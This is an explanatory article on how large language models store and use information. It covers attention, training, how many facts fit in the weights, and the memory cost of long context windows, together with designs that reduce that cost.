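# Are large language models limited by memory and by their statistical, brute-force design?

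## How a language model stores and uses information, and what critics say it lacks

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Each model's core is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Developers set the weights by training the network, mostly on text, and normally leave them fixed afterwards.

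Critics often say that large language models remember too little, match statistical patterns instead of reasoning, and improve only because companies keep adding data and computing power. The software architect Michael Stal makes nearly all of these complaints in his essay *On the limits of large language models*: the weights cannot adapt, information flows through the network in only one direction, training rewards correlation over understanding, and scale adds quantity without changing quality. Each complaint concerns a different part of how the models work, which this section explains first.

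### One sentence through the network

To process the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually make one token each, while rarer names are split into several. The older model GPT-2, for example, splits "Pietro Mennea" into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Beam, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the company Reflection, has about 152,000, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The software then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that the network can do arithmetic on.

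The vectors pass through a transformer, the network design that nearly all current language models use. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for translation. A transformer is a stack of layers, 52 in Beam, and each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step.

Attention is the step in which each token collects information from earlier tokens, weighted by relevance. The layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update the word "is", it multiplies the query of "is" with the key of each token up to that point, number by number, and adds up the products. A high sum means a good match. The layer scales these sums and converts them into shares that add up to 1, and "is" receives the values of all those tokens mixed in those proportions. In symbols, with q for the query, k and v for the keys and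 values, and d for the length of a key:

share of token j = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) ÷ Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d)

new information = Σⱼ (share of token j) × vⱼ

A mask sets the share of every later token to zero, so no token receives information from the text after it. Each layer runs several such comparisons, called attention heads, in parallel, using different weights.

The feed-forward step then processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a large matrix of weights, suppresses the weak results, and multiplies the rest by another matrix. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed interpreting this arithmetic as a memory. Each entry in the first matrix responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching entry in the second makes the tokens that tend to follow that pattern more likely. This is still an interpretation, but it has lasted. *Transformer Key-Value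 Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also treats the layer as a module for retrieving knowledge.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how models retrieve stored facts by disabling parts of two small models as they completed phrases such as "Beats Music is owned by". Early feed-forward steps add many associated facts to the last token of the company's name. Information about the relation, here ownership, reaches the final token, and attention heads in the upper layers then extract the fact that fits, "Apple". Cutting the links from the final token to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Geva and colleagues observed attention heads extracting the answer in roughly 70% of predictions, and they studied only phrases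 that the models completed correctly.

Completing the Dallas sentence takes two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes it. They found internal activity representing "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they replaced that activity with the pattern for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one. Their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the case shows that such steps can happen inside the network but doesn't establish how often they do.

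After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, here "Austin", adds it to the text and starts again. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it yields one new token. To avoid recomputing the whole text each time, the software keeps the keys and values of all tokens so far in a key-value cache. (The name invites confusion with the feed-forward "memories" above. The cache holds the text at hand, whereas the feed-forward weights hold what training left there.)

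### Training on text, then training on results

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network assigns probabilities to the next token in a passage. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "Austin" and the network gave it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; at 0.01, it is 4.6. An automatic procedure adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to more text. Beam's pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining was the main source of progress between 2018 and 2023. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the growth in pretraining from GPT-1 to GPT-4 at a factor of a million.

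Since then much of the effort has moved to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. An earlier variety relied on people's ratings of answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the newer kind, which needs no human ratings because a program can check the outcomes. Mathematics and code suit it well because final answers can be compared with known solutions and code can be run against tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason why reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models from 2024 on.

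The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a pretrained model and had it write 16 attempts at each question, with its reasoning before its answer. Such intermediate reasoning, which a model writes out and can read back, is its chain of thought. The reward depended on a correct final answer and a simple layout, and on nothing in the reasoning itself. Each attempt then received a score relative to its group:

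advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right layout and four reach the right answer. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. Over 10,400 rounds, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach that nobody had demonstrated to it at this stage. It also mixed English and Chinese, possibly because the scoring ignored the quality of the prose.

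This is why "it only predicts the next word" is true of a model's output but incomplete as an account of its training. The model still produces one token at a time, each drawn from a list of probabilities. Even the arithmetic of training can stay nearly the same. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) includes a method that discards failed attempts and applies the ordinary next-token objective to the rest. But the text being predicted is different. A token becomes probable in pretraining because somebody wrote it in that position, and in reinforcement learning because attempts containing it succeeded. Pretraining still supplies the starting point, since a model that never produced a right answer would have nothing to strengthen. But the later stage is no longer small. DeepSeek's run used about 5 million attempts, and Beam's used more than 100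 million in four weeks.

### Three places for information

Suppose a firm moves its office to a new address this week. There are three places where a model could find that address.

An address could be stored in a model's weights if the developers trained the model on a text that mentions it. But the weights stop changing when training ends, and Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Meets Brain* that weights hold knowledge as probabilities, not as exact records. A model can therefore produce a plausible address that is wrong.

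A user could also paste the address into the conversation. It is then part of the context window, which is limited to the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, and is physically stored in the key-value cache. Among the open-weight models in *You don't need long context* (2026), windows range from 200,000 to a million tokens, and a million tokens is equivalent to several long novels. The model itself keeps none of the conversation after it ends.

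Finally, information can be stored outside the model in a file, a database or a set of notes. The harness, which is the software around the model, keeps these notes, gives the model tools and selects its input at each step. Files can be as large as a disk allows and last as long as anyone keeps them, but they affect the next token only after the harness copies the relevant part into the context window. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant without such notes that rediscovers the layout of the same codebase every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the program on Friday.

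### Five claims inside one criticism

The criticism consists of five claims. Each needs its own evidence, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

1. The weights hold too little. On this view a model's knowledge is too small or too blurred to rely on. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, graded models on ten abilities taken from human intelligence testing, worth ten points each. GPT-5 got four points for retrieving stored knowledge, the same as GPT-4 two years earlier.

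2. The context window is too short, or models use it badly. Liang and colleagues report that models favour the beginning and end of a long text and tend to overlook the middle. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, add that outdated information in the context disturbs the recall of newer information far more than it does in people.

3. Models learn nothing after release. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero points for storing new long-term memories, and called this perhaps the most significant bottleneck of all. They regard long context windows and search tools as workarounds that hide the gap.

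4. Models match patterns instead of reasoning. Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute, in Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, calls their reasoning "next‑token prediction dressed up as a chain of thought". His description fits the early trick of asking a model to think step by step better than it fits training in which the written steps survive only if they lead to right answers. Song and colleagues are more careful. They trace many failures to attention that spreads too thin and to the next-token objective, but say outright that they do not aim to settle whether models reason as people do. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) locates the trouble in the architecture itself, and holds that written reasoning brings only partial relief.

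5. Progress depends on brute force that will run out. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that scaling language models will lead to human-level AI, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever dates the age of scaling to 2020–2025. Both statements appear in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, which also finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon.

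### A limit can exist without binding

Suppose a delivery van can carry a tonne. Its parcels never weigh more than 300 kilograms in total, and the driver runs out of time every day with parcels still on board. The driver could deliver more parcels with an extra hour, but not with a stronger van. Economists call the working day the binding constraint. If the firm starts delivering pianos, the load limit may become binding.

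The importance of a language model's limits also depends on the task and how the model is used. A million-token window is a hard limit, but it doesn't affect a model reading a twenty-page contract. It matters a great deal for a model working through ten years of a company's email, unless a good search tool can find the forty relevant messages. A proof that no transformer can do some calculation in a single forward pass doesn't rule out the same model doing it over thousands of passes, writing down intermediate results as it goes.

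Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a lack of memory limits a model's overall ability, just as an engine's weakest part limits its power. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total score on their test rose from 27 to 57 out of 100 while the score for memory storage stayed at zero, so the lack of memory did not stop progress elsewhere. But the total can't show whether memory limits overall ability, because it is a plain sum in which a complete lack of memory lowers the score by at most ten points. They warn that a system scoring 90 without memory would still be badly impaired. Testing models on work that takes weeks could show whether memory is a limit, and a clumsy workaround should count in the model's favour if it gets the job done with a reasonable amount of resources.

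Whether a limit matters in practice also depends on the date. In December 2026 the strongest models work as agents, which means they use tools and work through many steps unaided, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also settled famous open problems in mathematics and writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The best open-weight models are some months behind, so published measurements on them tend to understate what the leading systems can do. Much of the critics' evidence predates these developments. Hendrycks and colleagues cover models only up to GPT-5, and when Song and colleagues discuss how models reason about other people's beliefs, the newest system they name is o1-mini, from 2024.

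## How much knowledge fits in the weights

Judging whether the weights hold too little requires knowing how much they hold. Counting the facts a model can recite doesn't measure this, because the model may work out a correct answer from a rule instead of recalling it. For example, a model that gives the right value for 2 to the power of 100 may have stored the number or done the multiplication. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on strings of random tokens, which contain no rules to learn. Nothing learned from one string helps predict another, so whatever a trained model can predict about a string must be stored in its weights.

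### Counting bits with random strings

The unit of measurement is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Morris and colleagues used strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Identifying one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes 11 yes-or-no questions, since 2¹¹ = 2,048, so each string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

A model's predictions can shorten that description. With a standard compression method, a token to which the model gave probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits. An untrained model gives every token a probability of about 1/2,048 and saves nothing. Suppose that after training it gives each correct token a probability of 1/2. The whole string now costs only 64 bits, and the other 640 must be in the weights. In symbols, with pₜ for the probability of the token at position t:

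bits stored about a string = 704 − Σₜ log₂(1/pₜ)

The researchers train a model on sets of many sizes and add up how much information it memorizes about the strings in each set. The largest total is the model's capacity. For ordinary text, they use a different baseline. They measure how much better the trained model does than a reference model that has learned the language from much more text, so that only information about the particular training passages counts.

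The networks in the random-string experiment used the GPT-2 design and had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Each network memorised small sets of strings completely, but as the sets grew, the total amount memorised levelled off. A network with 6.9 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter across all sizes.

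Training networks with 32 bits per weight instead of 16 increased their average storage by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but on ordinary text, to predict whether an outsider could tell that a passage had been in the training data. Applying the 3.6 figure to commercial models therefore means extrapolating from much smaller ones, although the relationship is very regular over the range they measured. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters and got 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the earlier result at 32-bit precision. They measured only 3.04 bits after 16,000 training steps, and the figure was still rising slowly after 256,000, so short training runs understate capacity.

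### What a fact costs

Random strings measure raw storage. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured facts that a model can use to answer questions, and found room for fewer of them. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of invented people. Because they drew every detail at random from lists of known length, they could work out how much information a biography contains:

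log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

The numbers are the possible pronouns, birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers. The person's name takes some further bits.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 repetitions, they stored about 1 bit. The network's design made little difference at 1,000 repetitions. Even models without feed-forward layers came close to 2 bits, so attention layers can store facts too, and describing feed-forward weights as the model's memory is at best incomplete. Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training barely reduced capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

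Repetition probably explains part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits. Morris and colleagues trained each network on about 2 billion strings in total, counting repeats, so each string in a set of 36,000 would have appeared more than 50,000 times.

When each biography appeared in only one wording, the models could continue the original text but could answer hardly any questions about it. Varying the wording let them answer questions about the same facts and did not reduce the amount they stored.

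Real training text is much less favourable than the text in these experiments. Most facts appear rarely, among a great deal of material that nobody will ever ask about. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by filling seven eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, too many for the models to learn. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Adding a marker to the start of every useful biography, comparable to a website's name at the top of its pages, reduced the loss to a factor of 2 because the models learned from the marker which text was worth storing.

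### Room for the facts but not for the text

Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. They put the training text at around 7 terabytes, about 2,000 times as much. That estimate looks low, since at roughly four characters per token the text would fill about 60 terabytes. The weights have room for one bit per 520 tokens of training text. No known compression method comes close to that, so the model cannot have stored most of the text word for word. It can store passages that recur often, but for the rest it has to rely on patterns that many passages share. Morris and colleagues saw their models begin to do this once the training text exceeded the models' capacity.

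An encyclopaedia takes much less space to store. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of facts, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain together. Their estimate is a rough guess about how much knowledge those 20.5 billion words contain, but even if it is several times too low, a model with a trillion parameters would have plenty of room.

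*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests whether released models actually fill that capacity. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. A model with 500 million parameters can answer the easiest. The hardest include questions about the research field of computer scientists whose papers have between 10 and 50 citations. Li chose questions that a model can't answer by reasoning. For example, nobody can deduce the year a particular museum opened, and even if only 500 years are plausible, identifying the right one takes about 9 bits.

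Li built the five harder levels from questions that Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had failed. Many of these questions are about universities, journals and bridges listed in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure implies that the model could hold about 15 billion bits, so the theoretical limit is unlikely to be why it lacks these facts. More likely, they appear too rarely among everything else in the training text.

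### Knowledge follows size, not release date

Li compared 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in their scores (R² = 0.910), and each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. Storage grows in proportion to size, but scores grow much more slowly because a few facts are very common and a great many are very rare. Added storage therefore goes to facts that come up less often than those already stored.

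Size predicts other abilities much less well, because developers keep finding ways to get better results from small models. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposed a measure for this progress:

density = size a reference model would need for the same score ÷ the model's actual size

A model with 7 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 14 billion has a density of 2. The paper reports that density doubles roughly every three months. It also notes that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute ability, so density is always relative to a reference model and a choice of tests.

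Li found no such trend for obscure facts. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law implies a rise of 1.29 points a month. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models of a given size improved by about 2 points a month.

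Two researchers who post as Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) checked this result in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, using data from the first version of Li's study (April 2026). The result held when they allowed for differences between companies and model families, when they removed the models Li had used to sort the questions, and when they changed the scoring. They object only to Li's claim to have refuted the densing law, because that law was never meant to cover the recall of facts. They also suspect that some of the rise in density comes from training small models with more computing power.

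The flat trend shows that three years of better training methods gave models with a given number of weights more skill but not more obscure facts. It doesn't prove that the weights are full, because developers may have had little reason to train their models on the founding dates of minor sports clubs.

Li's most widely shared numbers held up much worse under the same check. Li had also run the calculation backwards to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models from their scores, and got 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, although the paper said it did not, which inflated small models' scores. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, but they don't trust that number either. Li replied that AI agents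 had produced the study in about four days and that posting it had been premature.

Li's revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 faulty questions. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. For models in general, the 90% interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction, and estimates above a trillion parameters rest on very few models of known size. The test is precise enough to distinguish a model with 10 billion parameters from one with a trillion, but not to determine which of two leading models is larger.

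### Why rare facts come out wrong

Whether a model recalls a fact depends more on how often the training text states that fact than on how famous its subject is. Among the best-known places and institutions in Li's test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but nearly all leave out the year it opened. Models do better on journals than the journals' fame would suggest, probably because every citation of an article repeats the journal's name next to a date.

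Models also gave wrong founding years in 37–47% of cases, but wrong capital cities in less than 1%. Any four-digit number in the right range looks plausible, so a model that lacks the correct year can still give a fluent, confident and false answer, which is a classic hallucination.

But a model that lacks a fact can say it doesn't know instead of giving a false answer, and how often it does so depends on its training. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 failed on the three hardest levels, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining 98–99% of the time. The later, small versions of GPT-5 had no more room for facts than GPT-4.1, but they gave a wrong answer in only 3–4% of such cases.

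That habit can lower a model's score. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions on the fifth level, where the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had declined 15%, and its overall score was 21.5 points lower. Li suspects that the newer model still held many of the facts it declined to give, although the test can't confirm this. If Li is right, the scores of cautious models understate what is in their weights.

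Other facts are stored in the weights, but the model fails to recall them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated missing facts from inaccessible ones in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and first tested whether a model had stored each one by giving it the original passage up to the word that completes the fact. Then they asked four ordinary questions about it, two of them in reverse. A model might know where Oasis played its first gig, yet fail to say which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as known only if the model answered all four questions correctly more often than not.

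GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not reliably recall 25–33% of them without written reasoning. When allowed to reason first, the models recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. Little-known facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but often more than 25 points less likely to be recalled. The models did worse on reversed questions, but not when they were given a choice of answers, which also suggests that they had stored the information.

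The storage figure may be somewhat too high, since a passage of about a hundred words can narrow down the answer even after the researchers have removed facts that are easy to guess. Wikipedia is also a favourable source, because developers give it priority in training and other websites copy it. Many of Li's hardest questions concern people who have no Wikipedia page, and on those, reasoning didn't help at all. Across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, reasoning added 2.3 points on average, mostly on questions of medium difficulty. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact that is hard to reach, but only if the fact was stored in the first place.

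A wrong answer about an obscure person may therefore have a different cause and remedy from a wrong answer about a minor Wikipedia article. More storage, or more training on the relevant text, would help with the person, while letting the model reason before it answers may be enough for the article.

### Adding storage without adding computation

A larger model can store more knowledge, but in a conventional design it also needs more computation for every token, because each forward pass uses all the weights. Most leading models avoid this with a mixture of experts. Each feed-forward step contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small selector chooses a few of them for each token. The other experts add storage but aren't used in the calculation for that token.

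Adding experts works well for storing facts. Allen-Zhu and Li built models with 32 experts per layer that used less than 9% of their weights for any one token. Counted over all their weights, these models stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than conventional ones. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a study from DeepSeek and Peking University, compared two models that were trained on the same text and use 3.8 billion parameters per token. One had 4.1 billion parameters in total and the other, with experts, had 26.7 billion. The larger model scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, a quiz test, compared with 33.0% for the smaller one. On PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects, it scored 19.2% compared with 15.1%.

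As in the controlled experiments, the total number of parameters in Li's data predicts the knowledge of such models better than the number active per token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Sturb and LawrenceC caution that part of this difference is an artefact, because the active counts all lie within a narrow range. The difference looks smaller in the typical error of size estimates, which in the first version of the data was a factor of 1.49 for estimates based on total parameters and 1.69 for those based on active parameters.

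Experts still take up space in the fast, expensive memory of the processors that run the model. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a lookup table, which they call Engram. They did so because ordinary transformers use several layers to identify what a familiar phrase refers to. One model took six layers to get from "Wales" through "Princess of Wales" to the woman named in "Diana, Princess of Wales".

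Engram replaces some of that work with a lookup. At two points in the network, it uses a fixed formula to convert the last two and the last three tokens into row numbers in a very large table. Each row contains a vector learned during training. The network compares the retrieved vectors with the current token's own vector, much as attention compares a query with a key, to get a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies the retrieved information by that number before adding it. If a phrase means something else in this context, or if two phrases share a row, the number can drop towards zero and suppress the retrieved information.

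Cheng and colleagues first gave the table 5.7 billion parameters and removed enough experts to keep the total at 26.7 billion. The PopQA score barely changed, from 19.2% to 19.4%, as one would expect if the number of facts a model stores depends mainly on its total number of parameters. Reasoning improved more, with the score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, rising from 50.9% to 55.9%. The lookup probably helped by leaving more layers free for other work, since the new model's fifth layer resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the old one. When they enlarged the table to 18.5 billion parameters without removing anything else, the PopQA score rose to 21.2%.

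So the table makes parameters easier to store, but it doesn't fit more facts into each one. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the rows in advance from ordinary memory, which is slower but more plentiful. A table of 100 billion parameters stored this way slowed the model by less than 3%. Replacing too many experts with table rows made the model worse, and the best results came from giving the table 20–25% of the parameters that are idle at any one token. The models were small and were trained on only 262 billion tokens, so it isn't known how much factual knowledge a table would add at the scale of a leading commercial model.

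None of these designs covers the whole long tail of rare facts, because each further gain in recall requires multiplying the storage. A search tool avoids this problem by putting the fact in the context window when someone needs it. Li cites Mallen and colleagues (2023), who found that retrieved text gave the right answer on little-known subjects where the model's weights alone did not. The model then has to recognise that it lacks the fact, so training it to decline when it doesn't know helps with search as well as honesty. A model that would otherwise answer "I don't know" can search instead, but if it produces a plausible year, there is nothing to trigger a search.

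The limit on stored knowledge most affects models that run on phones and other small devices, the use that Tsinghua University emphasises in its account of the densing law. If Li's flat trend continues, these models will keep getting better at working with facts they are given, but without a connection or a file to search, they will recall about as many obscure facts as a model of the same size did in 2023.

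## What it costs to hold a long text in memory, and designs that cost less

Text in the context window takes up far more room inside a computer than it does in a file. A little over two bytes are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 152,000. The key-value cache, however, holds a key and a value for that token in every layer of the network:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

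The 2 stands for the key and the value. A key-value head is one set of keys and values within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value. Take a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, which is typical of a conventional model with about 70 billion parameters:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

That is about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 328 gigabytes for a million tokens. The model's weights take 140 gigabytes, so a conversation that fills a million-token window needs more than twice as much memory as the model itself. The conversation wouldn't fit on Nvidia's Rubin, a recent AI processor with up to 288 gigabytes of memory (Sharma, 2026, *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*).

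### Why long texts take so long to process

Full attention compares every token with itself and all the tokens before it. The 1,000th token takes 1,000 comparisons and the 2,000th takes 2,000, so for a text of n tokens each attention head makes

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) ÷ 2 ≈ n²/2 comparisons

Doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. A thousand tokens need about 500,000 comparisons per attention head, and a million need about 500 billion. In *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) count the operations and find that computing the match scores, turning them into shares and mixing the values each take work proportional to the square of the text's length.

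This hardly matters for short texts, where attention is a small part of the network's work. But the rest of the work grows only in proportion to length, so attention eventually overtakes it. Sending one token through the example model's 70 billion weights takes about 70 billion multiplications. Attending to one earlier token takes 128 multiplications for the key and 128 for the value in each head of each layer, or about 1.3 million if the model has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers. Attention therefore becomes the larger part of the work for each new token after about 53,000 tokens. For the last token of a million-token text, attention takes about 19 times as much work as the rest of the network.

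The quadratic growth is most noticeable while a model reads a prompt. At this stage, the processor handles thousands of tokens at once and uses each number it fetches from memory for many of them, so arithmetic limits the speed.

When a model writes, it produces one token at a time, and the processors have to fetch the weights and the whole cache again for each one. Suppose a group of processors can fetch 10 terabytes a second and do 1,000 trillion multiplications a second, roughly the ratio found in current AI chips. At the end of a million-token text, fetching the cache for each new token takes 33 milliseconds, while the attention arithmetic takes 1.3 milliseconds. The processors therefore spend most of their time waiting for data, a problem engineers call the memory wall.

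Companies serve many users together so that they can fetch the weights once and produce a token for each user. They can't share the cache this way, because each conversation has its own, except for the part that covers any opening text several conversations have in common.

The fast memory that holds the cache, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is also scarce. It consists of stacked memory chips placed right next to the processor. HBM is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and Sharma reports that making one bit of it takes the manufacturing capacity for about three bits of conventional DRAM. Three companies make roughly 90% of the world's DRAM, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, and one of them, Micron, expects much tighter supply in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. According to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's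 *Memory price skyrockets*, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4%. Hart (2026), in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*, cites a Korean newspaper's report that the price of a 36-gigabyte stack of the newest HBM may rise from $600 to $1,300 in 2027. That would raise the price of the memory for a million-token cache from about $5,500 to $11,800. The shortage may not last, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the risk of later overcapacity. Meanwhile, a design that halves the cache lets a company serve about twice as many long conversations with the same memory.

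### Storing fewer numbers

The total for the example model depends heavily on the design:

| Design | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for each of 64 heads | 2,621 GB |
| Shared heads: 8 sets of keys and values for 64 heads | 328 GB |
| Latent attention: 576 numbers per token and layer | 92 GB |
| Shared heads, with 4,096-token windows in four of every five layers | 67 GB |
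| Shared heads, with linear attention in three of every four layers | 82 GB |
| Linear attention in every layer | 0.17 GB |

In the original transformer, each attention head had its own set of keys and values. With shared heads, or grouped-query attention, several heads use the same set, but each keeps its own query. The heads can still search for different things in the same stored descriptions. The example model already does this, with eight heads sharing each set. Sharing one set among all 64 heads would shrink the cache to 41 gigabytes, but this usually lowers quality, so designers tend to choose an intermediate number of sets.

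Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, compresses the keys and values instead. The network multiplies each token's vector by a matrix that turns it into a much shorter vector, c, and stores only that. Another matrix, U, can expand c into a key for each head. But the network doesn't have to rebuild the keys, because

q · (Uc) = (Uᵀq) · c

The model can transform the query once and compare it directly with all the short vectors. The same method works for the values. DeepSeek's V3 model stores 576 numbers per token and layer, 64 of which record the token's position. Each comparison involves 576 numbers instead of 128, so the design uses less memory but does more arithmetic. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile while the model is generating text, because the processors would otherwise be idle.

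A sliding window limits a layer's attention to the most recent tokens. If the window is 4,096 tokens long, the software can delete that layer's older keys and values. Information from further back can still get through, because the vectors of tokens inside the window may already contain it from earlier layers. Ten such layers could carry information across about 40,000 tokens. But each layer passes on only what the network mixed into a token's vector, so an exact number or name can easily get lost. Most designs therefore keep some layers with full attention, and these account for nearly all of the 67 gigabytes in the table.

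### Reading only the relevant part

Sparse attention keeps the whole text available but uses only a small part of it for each new token. In late 2025 DeepSeek released a model that does this with an indexer, a small component added to each layer. The indexer stores a short key for every token. When the model processes a new token, the indexer compares a short query with all of these keys, using low-precision arithmetic to save computation, and selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. Ordinary attention then runs on those tokens only. The indexer learns to score tokens by matching the share of attention that each would get under full attention.

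At a million tokens, the most computationally demanding step involves nearly 500 times fewer comparisons. According to the business technology site Verdict, DeepSeek reported little loss in quality and roughly halved its prices. But the cache doesn't shrink, because any earlier token might be selected later. The indexer also has to score every earlier token, so its work still grows with the square of the length, although each comparison takes much less computation.

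Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MSA*, tested Memory Sparse Attention on much longer texts, up to 100 million tokens. They chose that scale because of a rough estimate that human memory holds about a billion bits, which they converted to 200–300 million tokens. They started from a small open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, whose ordinary cache would take nearly 15 terabytes at 100 million tokens.

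The model first processes every document separately and divides it into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it averages the 64 keys into one and the 64 values into one. It does the same with a third set of vectors, the routing keys, used only for searching. When a question arrives, the model compares it with all the routing keys, gives each document the score of its best chunk, and selects the 16 highest-scoring documents. The model then attends to the averaged keys and values of those documents along with the question. Only the upper half of the layers do this, because the lower layers' vectors represented a document's meaning poorly.

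Chen and colleagues estimate that 100 million tokens take up about 169 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than the 160 gigabytes on their two processors. They therefore keep only the routing keys, about 56 gigabytes, in the processors' fast memory. The rest stays in the computer's ordinary memory until the model selects a document.

But averages of 64 tokens lose a lot of detail. To compensate, the model writes out the identifiers of the documents it selects, and the software adds their original text to the context. The model can then search again using the new information. Without the original text, the average score on four sets of questions fell from 3.69 to 2.33 out of 5. The system thus works more like a search engine inside the model, trained together with it, than like a window of 100 million tokens. Because the model processes each document separately, it can't interpret one in light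 of another until it has retrieved both.

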